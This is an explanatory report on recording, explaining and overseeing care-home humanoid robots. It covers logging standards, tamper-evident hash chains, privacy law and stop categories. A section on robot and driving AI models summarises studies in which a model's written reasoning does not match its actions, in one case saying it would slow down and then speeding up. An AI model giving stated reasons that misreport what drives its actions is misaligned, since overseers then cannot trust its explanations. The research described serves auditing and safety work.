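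### IEEE 7001 and its five audiences

Recording the right data is of little use if the people who need answers cannot get them. IEEE 7001-2021, which IEEE (2022) offers for free, is a standard for the transparency of autonomous systems, and its scope includes assisted-living robots. It defines levels of transparency for each of five audiences, with levels ranging from 0 (none) to 5 (the most achievable). An assessor checks whether the system has the property each level requires.

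Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) explained the draft version in *IEEE P7001*. Users need to understand what the robot is doing, for example by asking it why it did something. At a higher level, a resident might ask, "What would you do if I fell down?" and get a useful answer. Bystanders, such as the boy's mother, should be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine and, at higher levels, find out what data it collects about them. Safety certifiers need at least documents showing how the maker tested the robot, and may also need its source code and details of its training data.

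Accident investigators need a record of the events before and during the accident and, ideally, of the robot's internal decisions. Lawyers and expert witnesses use all of this, and may also want evidence about the maker's quality management or its assessment of ethical risks. A robot can serve one audience well and another badly. The humanoid might keep an excellent log for investigators while the boy's mother does not know that it is filming, so a care home should ask for all five levels before it buys.

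The working group meant Level 1 to match what a well-designed system of the time already offered or could easily add. Some higher levels depended on research still under way, and the group warned that transparency can be very difficult to design into neural networks. The group, which Winfield chaired, also called a flight-recorder function essential, so its view is not independent support for the ethical black box.

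*Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots* describes an experiment in which researchers used the standard's levels for users and bystanders to design a service robot's explanations, gestures and signs. But the standard describes only in general terms what the system should make discoverable to investigators, so makers still need a detailed data format.

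### ISO/IEC 24970 and the logging of AI systems

ISO and IEC are preparing a more detailed standard on logging, ISO/IEC 24970, which covers AI systems of all kinds. Voting on the draft closed in February 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the standard had just reached the final-draft stage. DIN still lists the German version as a project, and a European catalogue gives June 2027 as the publication date for the European edition. Makers can use the draft for planning but should not yet claim to comply with a finished standard.

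In the 2025 draft, a log entry can contain a time stamp, the source of the entry, a code for the type of event, the data, and a measure of severity. The maker must decide which events to detect and log based on risk. It must also log relevant inputs and outputs often enough to manage the risk, as far as technically feasible. One of the draft's examples is logging more often during a cyberattack. By the same reasoning, the humanoid could log twice a second in an empty corridor and fifty times a second when carrying a hot drink near a child.

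VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German technical association, lists three triggers for logging: ordinary operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. For errors, the log should include retries, fallback measures, and whether the system notified a user or passed the problem to a person. The log would therefore show if the humanoid called for help and nobody came.

The draft also requires makers to use the technical documentation to justify the accuracy of time stamps and any limits due to storage or privacy, and to specify what happens when the log runs out of memory. A competent reader of the documentation would then notice if a maker relied on two-second intervals around running children.

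The draft's main limitation for robots is that it is general. It sets no fixed format, offers only an example data structure in an annex, and has no special list of fields for machines that carry things near people. According to its introduction, developers also cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running. Makers should therefore review their triggers as near misses accumulate, and treat a change to the log as part of a software update.

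CEN's draft builds on the ISO/IEC text and links it to European law. Its definition of traceability includes being able to check from the logs that a system was working as the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose, so the software field in the sample entry is essential. If a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the provider must keep logs until people can identify the harm and attribute it to the system. This might take months if a robot repeatedly gave a resident the wrong medication, whereas a serious scald is obvious at once. The compact log is small enough to keep that long.

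### When several systems share one task

The tea errand may involve more than one company's software. A server might turn speech into text, another supplier's language model might plan the steps, the robot's own model might move the arm, and a remote operator might take over at the door. Even if each system keeps an accurate log, an investigator might not be able to tell which of them sent the robot past the sofa.

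Developers of AI agents, programs that plan and carry out tasks using other software, face the same difficulty. Auditability means that authorised people can reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both during a task and afterwards. To make this possible, the log should include the plans the agent rejected and any stored information that influenced its choice, as well as its final actions. If the humanoid filled the mug to the brim because it remembered that the resident likes a full cup, the log should show that it used this memory.

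Several parties share the work of keeping such a trail. The developer builds the logging, the deployer adapts it to the place where the agent works, and whoever runs the system that coordinates the others has to keep their records consistent. The humanoid's maker would probably have this last job. It could give each errand a task number, like the one in the sample entry, and require every supplier to include it in their logs. It would also need to synchronise the clocks.

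Users should also have a simpler record of their own. A care worker who returns to the lounge and finds tea on the floor could read on a screen that the robot stopped suddenly at 15:42 because a child ran towards it. She could then check the child for burns without waiting for the maker to analyse the full log.

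## Reconstructing why the robot acted

After the near miss in the lounge, an investigator would want to know what the robot did, which inputs and software produced that action, and why the robot took it instead of another. The sample log entry records the first two. It also shows why the robot made the hard stop, because a written rule triggered it.

However, the entry does not show why the learned model proposed that the robot keep walking to the armchair. The model may have failed to detect the boy, predicted that he would get out of the way, or repeated a pattern from training data in which nobody ran. Each fault needs a different repair, but all three could leave the same log entry.

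### Decision traces in a system with written rules

It is easiest to reconstruct why a robot acted when the robot uses explicit rules to choose from a list of actions. *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (Temel, 2026) presents TRACE, a framework for recording such choices. TRACE links each detected person or object to the sensor readings behind the detection. It then builds a causal graph, a network of arrows from evidence to conclusions, with a probability on each arrow. It stores the alternatives to the chosen action, the reason for the choice, and counterfactuals (conditions under which the robot would have acted differently). Finally, it compares the intended movement with the actual one.

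In Temel's example, a warehouse robot stops for a worker 1.5 metres away. The graph runs from the laser scan through a cluster of points, a pedestrian, a distance and a collision risk of 0.70 to the decision to stop. According to the counterfactuals, the robot would have slowed down instead if the worker had been at least 2 metres away, and continued if the risk had been below 0.2. For the humanoid in the lounge, a similar entry could record that it would have stopped gently if the boy had been at least 2.95 metres away.

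Temel tested TRACE on 500 decisions in a simulated warehouse, across five scenes, including one with a forklift on a collision course. Temel deliberately damaged some records, for example by cutting off 2% of the stated reasons. TRACE linked 98.6% of decision factors to sensor evidence, achieved 99.0% continuity over time, and kept 98.1% of decisions reconstructable. It added about 0.12 milliseconds per decision.

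These results largely reflect the failure rates that Temel chose. A decision counts as reconstructable if the log contains the action, the alternatives and a reason, even if the reason is wrong. If a robot mistook the boy for a chair and logged "path clear" as its reason, the decision could still count. Temel writes that 23 of the 500 decisions were not fully reconstructable, which would make the score 95.4%, not 98.1%. The much lower scores for rival methods are estimates, because Temel did not run those methods. Temel acknowledges that the study did not test whether investigators find the records useful.

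### Does TRACE satisfy the AI Act and ISO 13482?

Temel argues that TRACE meets the EU AI Act's requirements on logging, transparency and human oversight. The argument is strongest for logging, since the Act requires high-risk systems to keep logs that make their operation traceable. Temel relies on the records having "complete temporal continuity" and being "immutable", but the simulation lost 1% of them and the paper describes no mechanism to prevent tampering.

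The argument is weaker for oversight. Under the Act, people should be able to override the system, and a better record does not give a care worker a way to stop the robot. On explainability, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) point out in *Can AI be Auditable?* that the Act prescribes no specific technique for achieving it, so using TRACE cannot by itself prove compliance.

Temel also presents TRACE as a basis for complying with ISO 13482. That standard covers the whole machine, and a decision log cannot show that a humanoid stays upright or that its arm stops in time. But the log could show whether protective measures work in use, which would help the maker update its risk assessment.

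### Why a learned policy is harder to explain

TRACE can record alternatives only if the robot's software compares them, and a vision-language-action model may not. π0.5, for example, refines random numbers into a short trajectory without first listing and scoring options such as "stop", "swerve" and "continue". An engineer can run it again with different random numbers to get other trajectories, but those are movements the model could have produced, not options it rejected. Models that predict movement tokens do give each possible token a probability, but one token may stand for a slight turn of the wrist, which an investigator would not recognise as an alternative.

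Separate modules make faults easier to locate. In the driverless taxi accident, for example, Yang and colleagues could distinguish the perception error from the planning error. A model that learned perception and movement together may have no such boundary between the two. Engineers can still investigate such a model by replaying the recorded input, changing one input at a time, examining the model's internal activity, and asking it to explain its actions.

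### Replaying the event and changing one input

To replay an event, an engineer feeds the recorded images, instruction and joint positions into the same version of the model, using the same random numbers. If the model produces the same movement, the record contains enough to account for it. If not, the record is missing something, such as a stored memory or a command from a remote operator. The robot must save the random numbers and the exact images the model received, because compressed video may differ enough to change the result.

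Replaying the decision with different random numbers shows how typical the action was. If the model proposes walking on in 97 of 100 replays, the fault is systematic. If it does so in only three, the error was a rare result of chance, though it would still occur often across a fleet of 10,000 robots. These replays do not show which part of the scene influenced the model's proposal.

To find that out, the engineer can change one input and run the model again. If erasing the boy from the images makes no difference, his presence probably did not affect the proposed movement. The engineer could also move him back in the images, ten centimetres at a time, to find where the model would have slowed the robot. This produces a counterfactual like TRACE's, but the engineer has to find it by experiment because there is no rule to read it from.

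The editing has to remove an object's visible traces as well as the object itself. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) removed objects from driving scenes along with their shadows and reflections. They discarded scenes where traces remained, such as the glare of a removed car's tail light. The method can also miss a cause when another cause would have produced the same action. If the resident's request and the robot's usual route would each have sent it past the sofa, removing only one does not change its path.

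Changing only the instruction can show whether the robot's movement depends on it. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) gave π0.5 no instruction at all. It completed 31.6% of tasks in a set where the scene made the goal fairly clear and 5.8% in a more ambiguous set. With correct instructions, it completed over 90% of both. When they told it *not* to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 trials. If a resident says "Don't bring the tea" and the robot brings it, an accurate transcript in the log shows that speech recognition worked, but it doesn't show whether her words influenced the movement.

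### Reading the model's internal activity

Activations are the numbers that pass between the layers of a neural network as it computes. Engineers use activation patching to find out which activations matter. They run the model on two inputs that differ in one respect, such as "the left plate" and "the right plate". They copy one layer's activations from the first run into the second and measure how much the output changes. A large change means the layer carries information that affects the robot's movement.

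Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, applied this method to π0.5 and another robot model, GR00T N1.7. Both models reacted strongly when a direction in the instruction was reversed, but comparatively little when the instruction named an object that was not there. A faster approximation of the method was reliable for GR00T N1.7 but not for π0.5, so investigators would need to check their tools on each model. Wulff and Cangelosi stress that their tests show where language influences the movement, not whether the model interprets the instruction correctly.

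Activations can also reveal causes that an ordinary log would miss. Grant and colleagues recorded π0.5's activations during one task and inserted them while it was doing another. In simulation, the robot's movements followed the first task 99.6% of the time, excluding moments too close to call. The effect was much weaker in two of the other models. The researchers then tested a real arm, moving the first task's object 10 to 15 centimetres. With the inserted activations, the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials, sometimes closing its gripper on air. Without them, it went to the new position. The copied activations had therefore stored the object's location rather than its identity. A similar fault could make a home robot set down a mug where a table used to be.

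Finding information inside a model does not prove that the model used it. In the same study, a simple classifier could identify the type of instruction from the activations with over 99% accuracy, even though the instruction often had little effect on behaviour. An engineer who finds a signal for "child" must therefore change that signal and see whether the robot's movement changes too. Häon, Stocking and colleagues did this for signals related to speed and direction, including on a physical arm, in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025). This requires access to the model's weights, so an outside investigator would need the maker's cooperation.

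### Asking the model for its reasons

Logging the short reasoning text that some models write before they move may not record why the robot acted. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes functional reasoning, which improves performance, from faithful reasoning, which reflects how the model arrived at its action. Even text that matches the action may be a rationalisation, because the model can compute the movement without relying on the text.

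In DeepThinkVLA, a robot-arm model, the reasoning text often does not match the arm's movements. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined cases where the text stated an intention to grasp or release something. The gripper moved as stated in 9.0% of them, moved the opposite way in 14.9%, and did not noticeably move in 76.1%. The researchers checked only the next ten movement steps, so the gripper may sometimes have moved later, but this does not explain the opposite movements. In a separate test of 100 episodes, the arm succeeded 86% of the time with its own reasoning, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no reasoning. These differences were not statistically significant.

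However, the text can matter when the images don't determine the goal. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) gave the same model wrong instructions in scenes where only language determined the goal. Inserting the reasoning it would have written for the correct instruction restored much of its lost success. This fits Grant and colleagues' finding that instructions matter most in ambiguous scenes.

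Most of the other evidence on models that control movement comes from driving. Manalu and colleagues checked whether a model's planned path went to the side its reasoning named. AutoVLA's path did in 187 of 202 scenes, but Alpamayo-1.5's did in only 71 of 155, slightly worse than a coin toss. Even a good match does not prove that the reasoning caused the action. In *VLADriveBench*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested three models and found that ORION had the best match between reasoning and speed. When they shuffled the words of a reasoning text that made ORION slow down, the model slowed almost as much. When they replaced the text with the word "depicts" repeated over and over, it slowed nearly twice as much.

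Studies of Alpamayo-1.5 differ on whether its reasoning affects how it drives. When Nguyen and colleagues inserted reasoning about a car ahead on an empty road, the vehicle travelled 20 metres less in about six seconds. Karnik and colleagues also found that it braked in response to corrected reasoning. Yet *CausalDriveBench* (2026) calls its reasoning "functionally decorative". Manalu and colleagues' results fall in between, since changing the meaning of the text moved the path at most about a fifth as much as blanking the cameras.

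Test conditions may explain part of the disagreement. Nguyen and colleagues used simulated streets unlike the model's training data, which probably weakened the influence of the images, and they treat their effect sizes as an upper bound. The type of edit also matters. *Why2Speak* (2026) reports that cutting a model's reasoning short changed many decisions, but replacing the missing part with neutral filler changed even more. A test that only deletes text can therefore exaggerate how much the text's content matters.

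Training can improve faithfulness, but the models still perform poorly. Foutter and colleagues rewarded a driving model for reasoning that was consistent with the scene and with its actions, then added hazards such as falling cyclists to 66 images. The model's reasoning and path were both appropriate to the hazard in 7.6% of cases, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo-1.5, a difference of about two scenes. Another model in the test wrote that it should slow down and then sped up.

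Pressure to react quickly may make the problem worse. *Fast ECoT* (2025) found that a robot model's actions generally depended less on its reasoning when the two ran separately to save time. Makers that use a general-purpose language model as a planner cannot count on its developer to have established whether the model's stated reasoning is faithful. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests.

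The robot's log should therefore label this text "stated reason", not "cause". It is still useful as a lead. If the humanoid wrote "the path is clear", an engineer could first check whether the model had detected the boy.

### What residents, care workers and engineers need

*Personalized causal explanations of a robot’s behavior* points out that residents, medical staff, family members and technicians in a care home may need different explanations of the same event. After the spill in the lounge, suitable answers might look like this:

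| Person | Likely question | Useful answer | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident | Where is my tea? | "I stopped because a child ran in front of me, and some tea spilled. Please stay seated while I call someone." | Safety function's log |
| Care worker | Is anyone in danger, and can the robot carry on? | Hot tea spilled near a child at 15:42. Check him and the floor. Hot drinks are off until you switch them back on. | Log and current robot status |
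| Engineer | Why did the model propose walking on? | It does so in 97 of 100 replays, and erasing the boy makes no difference. | Replays and edited images |

User studies support giving residents and staff short, practical answers. In *The Effects of Stakeholder Perceptions on the Use of Humanoid Robots*, older adults agreed more strongly than professional caregivers that a robot should tell an older person what to do if it has a problem. *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots* (2026) compared three kinds of explanation, and participants preferred the one that balanced detail with clarity. Explaining a movement before it happens also helps. *Should robots display what they hear?* cites a study in which people felt more comfortable with a medical robot that announced moves such as "I am going to come closer now". Later work with the same robot suggested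 that showing people its inner processing might hinder the interaction.

Users may care more about other questions than about why a robot acted. Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, showed 100 people videos and descriptions of household robots and collected 1,893 questions that these people would want to ask the robots. Participants rated questions about what the robot would do in hypothetical situations and how it makes sure it acts correctly as most important. Why-questions came second to last among the 12 categories. Novices asked more about simple facts, such as what the robot had done, while experienced users asked more about difficult situations and how the robot makes decisions. The participants were 32 years old on average, so care home residents may have different priorities.

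Wachowiak and colleagues also warn that a language model without access to the robot's logs may make up its answers. The risk is greatest for hypothetical questions, because there is no past event to check the answer against. Suppose the boy's mother asks, "What will you do if he runs at you again?" The robot can answer reliably about its safety function, which follows a written rule. But if its language model says the robot will wait by the door until the boy has gone, the model controlling its legs may not do so. The maker should limit such answers to written rules and test results, and have the robot say "I don't know" to the rest.

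## Protecting the record and the household's privacy

The images that could explain why the humanoid kept walking also show a resident in her armchair, her grandson and perhaps the pills on her table. Images from other errands may show her bedroom. In 2017, *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* listed the privacy of such recordings as an open research question. Investigators also worry that the maker, which usually stores the record, may be the party under investigation after an accident.

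A lawsuit over a car crash shows what can go wrong. In 2019, a Tesla using the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system hit a young couple in Florida, killing one and severely injuring the other. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash* that, within moments, the car uploaded a recording of what its cameras had detected, then marked its own copy for deletion. Tesla told the people suing it that it did not have the recording. In 2024, a hacker working with their lawyers found the copy in the car's computer, and Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along. The recording showed that the car had detected a pedestrian about 116 feet away, or roughly 1.3 seconds away at 62 miles an hour. Both sides argued that this helped their case.

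The judge did not find enough evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but ordered it to pay for recovering the data. The jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million. The judge upheld the verdict in February, according to Insurance Journal (2026), and Tesla's appeal was still pending in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports the appeal. Even if Tesla was only clumsy, as its lawyer said, the victims' side nearly went to trial without the recording.

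### How a hash chain reveals changes

A tamper-evident log lets people detect any later change or deletion. It relies on a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short code. The same data always produce the same code, but changing one character produces a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find other data with the same code.

The robot builds and protects the log in three steps:

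1. It includes in each entry the hash of the entry before, then calculates the new entry's own hash.
2. At regular intervals, it signs the latest hash with a secret key, which shows which robot the hash came from.
3. It sends the signed hash to a third party, which notes when it arrived.

Here are three entries from the lounge. The hashes are invented and shortened to four characters, whereas real ones often have 64.

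| Entry | Content | Hash of previous entry | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 418205 | 15:42:07.200, walking, nobody detected | E21B | 7D10 |
| 418206 | 15:42:07.300, child 2.00 m away, hard stop | 7D10 | C4E2 |
| 418207 | 15:42:07.400, braking, mug tilted | C4E2 | 19AF |

Suppose the third party holds 19AF. Someone at the maker then changes "2.00 m" to "1.20 m" so that it looks as if the robot could not have stopped in time. The hash of entry 418206 becomes 58B3, but the next entry still contains C4E2, so the chain is broken. The person can repair it by writing 58B3 into entry 418207, but that changes the last hash to, say, A60D, which doesn't match the third party's 19AF.

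Without the third party, the person could recalculate the whole chain and nobody would notice. The signature would not help if the maker had a copy of the robot's secret key.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested a log of this kind for AI agents. The log revealed every attempted edit, deletion and reordering, with no false alarms. It added 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per entry. The extra bytes would roughly double the size of the humanoid's compact log, to 36 MB an hour.

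Bindschaedler and colleagues stored the hashes on a public blockchain, a database copied across many independent computers, at about $2.30 per thousand. Over a ten-hour day, storing one every ten seconds would cost $8.28 per robot, and storing one a minute would cost $1.38. Someone who takes over the robot can rewrite everything since the last stored hash, so a longer interval leaves more of the record exposed. They accept that a time-stamping service may be cheaper and simpler if the parties agree on one beforehand. A care home and a robot maker can do that in their contract.

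Someone also has to check the log. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach assume that whoever keeps the log is untrustworthy, so auditors demand proof that old entries are still there. The hashes are arranged in a tree, so proving that one entry belongs to a log of a million takes only about 20 hashes. An investigator can then verify the entry for 15:42 without seeing the rest of the resident's day. In *Accountability of Things* (2023), smart devices can keep receipts for each other's logs, so a care home's alarm system could hold receipts for the robot's log.

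A hash chain cannot show that an entry was true when the robot wrote it, so it preserves the robot's perception errors too. It also cannot show that the log is complete. A missing entry number reveals a deletion, but not an event that never reached the recorder. If the robot must write ten entries a second, any pause in recording will at least be noticeable.

The chain also cannot recover lost data. In the Florida case, a lodged hash could have proved that the recording existed, but the victims' lawyers would still have needed a copy.

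### Privacy measures and what they cost an inquiry

A log that nobody can alter can still allow private footage to be deleted if the footage is stored outside it. Bindschaedler and colleagues keep only hashes and basic details in the chain and store the encrypted content separately. A care home could then delete a video without breaking the chain. The remaining hash would show that a video had existed, but not what was in it.

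The most protective measure is to process images inside the robot and discard them at once. In an example from the law firm CMS's *Data protection and Physical AI*, only a message such as "Person two metres away, evasive manoeuvre initiated" leaves the sensor. But if the message is wrong, an investigator has no image to check it against. Replacing cameras with laser scanners does not solve the privacy problem, because people's body shape and gait can still identify them.

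Blurring faces lets staff review an incident without seeing who was in the room, but an engineer cannot replay the robot's decision from blurred images. The robot could keep a blurred copy for staff and an encrypted original for investigators. As CMS points out, the blurred copy is not legally anonymous while the original exists.

Keeping recordings only briefly limits how much anyone can misuse. In 2018, Germany's Federal Court of Justice said that constant dashcam recording breaches data protection law, but that brief storage around an incident may be justified. CMS applies the same reasoning to robots. The 30-second video buffer fits this reasoning well. The day-long buffer would be harder to defend, although some medication errors may go unexplained without it. A care home could delete clips of near misses after a month and keep clips of injuries until any claim is settled. Product law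 may set minimum periods for some records.

The robot can also stop recording in bedrooms and bathrooms while still using its cameras to navigate. The French data protection authority, CNIL, allows fixed cameras in nursing home bedrooms only after an incident and an investigation that shows mistreatment, according to IAPP's *CNIL publishes guidance on nursing home surveillance*. If the nursing home proposes the camera, the resident can refuse, adds Le Quotidien du Médecin. A robot's incident recorder serves a different purpose, but a maker should expect similar caution. If the robot doesn't record in bedrooms, however, the compact log would be its only record of a fall beside the bed, where a frail resident is often alone.

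With encryption, the robot can keep more evidence, provided the right people control the keys. Bindschaedler and colleagues give each event its own key, so an auditor can decrypt three events out of a thousand and no others. But whoever holds the master key can decrypt everything. To prevent this, the robot can split each key among several parties.

Suppose the key is the number 7. The robot picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x. It gives the care home the point (1, 10), the maker (2, 13) and an independent body (3, 16). Any two of these points determine the line, and the key is the value where it crosses the vertical axis. A single point doesn't narrow down the key, because every possible key has a line that passes through that point. Real systems use the same principle with enormous numbers and arithmetic that wraps around.

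The robot must then erase the original key, and an outside tester should confirm that it does. With three shares, an inquiry can go ahead even if one party refuses or goes bankrupt. However, the care home and the maker could open footage together without telling the resident, so the system should log every opening.

### Residents, guests and care workers under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers information about identifiable people. Most duties fall on the controller, which decides why and how to use the data. A family that uses a robot purely for its own household is exempt. CMS stresses that this exemption does not cover the maker, which is usually the controller for whatever it processes in its cloud. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national regulators, wants the exemption read narrowly for video, according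 to Hunton's *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Data Processing Through Video Devices*. A household whose robot films the street from the doorstep may not be exempt.

A care home is typically the controller of the data its robots record, and the maker processes that data on its behalf. But a maker that uses the data for its own fault analysis or to train its models becomes a controller too, and needs its own legal basis for counting hard stops across the fleet.

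The GDPR gives health data extra protection. A log that mentions a resident's pills or a fall probably contains health data, so the controller needs a specific ground for using it, such as explicit consent or the provision of care. Consent is a weak basis when the resident has dementia, because it has to be informed and she has to be able to withdraw it, which is difficult if she forgets that the robot is recording. The GDPR has no special procedure for adults who cannot consent, so national law determines who may decide for her.

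*Views of Caregivers on the Ethics of Assistive Technology* refers to a legal principle that anything done for people who lack capacity should restrict their rights as little as possible. This principle favours a robot that saves a minute of video around a hard stop over one that films all day. The study also raises the question of whether a camera at home might restrict a person less than having to move out.

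CMS thinks makers usually can't rely on safety law to justify recording, because it requires them to manage risks but lets them choose how. A law that specifically requires logging, as the AI Act will for high-risk systems, does provide a legal basis. The compact log should therefore be easier to justify than video. An emergency can justify sending a picture of a resident who has collapsed, but not filming her constantly in case she collapses.

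The boy's mother has no contract about the robot, and negotiating consent with her at the lounge door is hardly practical. For guests, the controller would normally rely on its legitimate interests, which it must weigh against the guests' own interests. "Visitors not asked" in the sample log entry is therefore not necessarily a breach, but the home must still inform visitors. CMS suggests signs, a light that shows when the robot is recording, and a code on the robot that links to the full privacy notice. The G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities (2026) advise makers of connected home devices to consider how children are likely to use the devices and whether children need more privacy.

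Care workers, by contrast, cannot easily refuse what their employer wants. In Germany, the works council has a say over any device capable of monitoring staff, including the humanoid, whether or not the employer intends to use it that way. The share of the robot's calls for help that go unanswered after a minute is a useful safety indicator, but the log behind it also shows which care worker was slow. A home that wants honest reports should rule out using the log for appraisals.

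### The right to the robot's data

The EU Data Act gives users of connected products a right to the data their use generates, and CMS's *Physical AI* confirms that a connected robot counts as such a product. The Act has applied since September 2025, and since 12 September 2026 makers have had to design new products so that users can access the data. The user is whoever owns or rents the robot, so the care home, or a family with its own robot, could request the log and pass it to an independent engineer.

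The right has gaps that matter after an accident. It does not cover images that the robot processes in temporary memory and immediately discards. It covers raw and lightly processed data, but a maker may argue that the robot's risk estimates are the maker's own analysis and fall outside the Act. The right also does not override privacy law, so if the footage shows the boy, the care home needs a separate legal basis under the GDPR to receive it.

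The resident and the boy's mother are not users in this sense, but they can use the GDPR's right of access to request personal data about the resident or the boy. The controller may have to blur other people first.

### What people say about being recorded

The closest evidence on residents' views comes from fixed cameras. In *Digital alarm system with safety sensor and camera in special housing facilities*, Huskic Beslic, Gillsjö and colleagues (2026) interviewed 17 residents of Swedish care housing, aged 67 to 98, who had ceiling cameras. Many felt safer because staff would see a fall. One called the system "an invasion of privacy", and some said they would not have accepted it in their former homes. Several wanted a light to show when someone was watching.

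One resident had learned to switch the system off when her grandchildren visited, because their jumping kept bringing staff running. Her choice was sensible, but a robot switched off in the same way would have no recording of the boy and the tea. The switch should probably turn off live viewing and leave the incident buffer running, as long as residents know it is still recording.

Families are often more willing than professionals to record. Green, Dao and colleagues (2026), in *Social robot design preferences as reported by stakeholders*, surveyed 90 family members and friends of people with dementia, 11 people with dementia and 15 professionals. Family, friends and people with dementia favoured keeping data for safety, and one person with dementia wanted recordings that could reveal elder abuse. Professionals emphasised privacy and consent more. The contrast is only suggestive because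 two of the three groups were small.

Attitudes can change when relatives see the footage or appear in it. In *Dilemmas in the usage of community-based home care and smart home care*, a son who had installed a camera in his mother's room felt uncomfortable watching her change clothes. Some care workers were also concerned that robots were monitoring their work, according to *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Robots in Long-Term Care Homes*. *Attitudes Towards Remote Monitoring for Falls Prevention* found that doctors considered video more intrusive for themselves than for patients. One feature that reassured people in hospitals was that the system could not record, but an investigator would want a recording.

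The robots would film residents more than anyone else, but residents' views are the ones researchers know least about. *Values of Stakeholders Involved in Applying Surveillance Technology for People With Dementia* reviewed 20 articles that covered residents, and 17 of them relied at least partly on other people to describe the residents' views. In *Between empowerment, patronization, and surveillance*, a man with dementia who was asked about a camera that tracks people to read their emotions said, "I'd rather go somewhere else".

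A robot that carries a camera from room to room may provoke stronger reactions than a ceiling sensor, but there is little evidence either way. *The Deployment and Use of Social Robots for Home-Based Healthcare* (Karaosmanoglu, Rozendaal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 39 studies of robots in real homes and found limited attention to ethical and legal questions.

### Who should hold the record

The maker has the best practical case for holding the record, because its engineers can interpret the data and need reports from the whole fleet to find faults. But the Florida lawsuit shows why the maker should not hold the only copy.

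A care provider already keeps confidential health records and is close to the resident. *Who Owns The Robot?*, by Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues, describes workshops in which participants discussing robots for mental wellbeing seemed to trust a healthcare provider with their data more than an employer. But a care home is both a healthcare provider and an employer, and its robot records staff as well as residents. The care home may also be at fault, for example if staff took the lid off the mug.

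Of the four candidates, the insurer has the weakest claim to routine access. It has a financial reason to find out what caused an accident, and could require good records as a condition of cover. But it also gains by paying as little as possible, and might use footage of a resident's unsteady walk to raise the premium.

A public body, such as an accident investigator, has no stake in who pays, and it doesn't need the video from people's homes. A government archive of that video would alarm many residents, and a single breach could expose thousands of them. The robots can send hashes instead. If 10,000 robots each send a 32-byte hash every minute for ten hours a day, the public body receives less than 200 MB a day, with no images.

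Dividing the record is probably the best arrangement. The maker would receive the compact log for fleet safety, with names removed. The care home would store the encrypted clips, with a backup elsewhere, and the public body would hold the hashes and one share of each key. A private household has no care home to act as a second holder, so the public body's role matters more there. Without that body, a family in dispute with the maker may have to rely on the maker's copy.

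## Human oversight in homes and care facilities

After an accident, a well-protected log can show that the humanoid carried a full mug towards a running child. Oversight gives people a chance to prevent the accident or limit the harm. They can approve an action before the robot starts it, watch the robot and interrupt it, set limits that apply even when nobody is watching, or review what happened and change something for next time. Who can do these things depends on where the robot works and the time of day.

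| Form of oversight | Private home | Visiting carer | Care-home night shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve beforehand | Resident, or a relative by phone | Carer, for tasks in the care plan | Worker on duty, by handset |
| Watch and interrupt | Resident if able, or a relative or remote operator through the cameras | Carer, while in the same room | Usually nobody for more than a few minutes |
| Set standing limits | Owner or relative, within the maker's own limits | Care agency, with the resident or family | Manager, during the day |
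| Review afterwards | Relative, or the maker if the household shares data | Carer, at the start of the next visit | Night worker and manager, at the morning handover |

*Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026), a review published in October, contrasts care homes with private homes. Care homes usually have staff on site, scheduled rounds and a set procedure for calling for help, while private homes have no formal staff and often have long gaps between visits. The review deals largely with robots that talk to residents or host video calls. Most robots now in care homes handle few objects or none, so there is little direct evidence about supervising robots that carry hazardous items such as hot tea.

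Staff can be in the building without watching the robot. If a robot works ten hours a day, a carer who visits for half an hour twice a day sees at most one of those hours. On a night shift, suppose one worker is responsible for five robots, and each asks for approval four times an hour. If each request takes 30 seconds, answering them takes ten minutes of every hour, and some will arrive while the worker is helping someone out of bed. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues warn that staff may disable a system whose alerts disrupt their work. Laura Vogel, who studies care work at TU Wien, argues in All About Industries that technology degrades care staff if they have to clean up after a machine and have less time for care.

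### Why cutting the power is unsafe

A person can interrupt a robot in different ways, and the electrical safety standard IEC 60204-1 defines three categories of stop. Category 0 cuts the power immediately. Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled halt and then cuts the power. Category 2 brings it to a halt and leaves the power on. For emergency stops, ISO 13850 requires category 0 or 1.

Category 0 works well for a machine that stays put without power. A humanoid on two legs falls over. If a robot of height *L* toppled stiffly, like a plank, the top of its head would hit the floor at a speed of

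v = √(3gL)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For a robot as tall as NEO, at 1.68 metres, that is about 7 metres a second, or 25 kilometres an hour. A limp robot would probably buckle at the knees and land more slowly, but nobody could predict where the mug would go.

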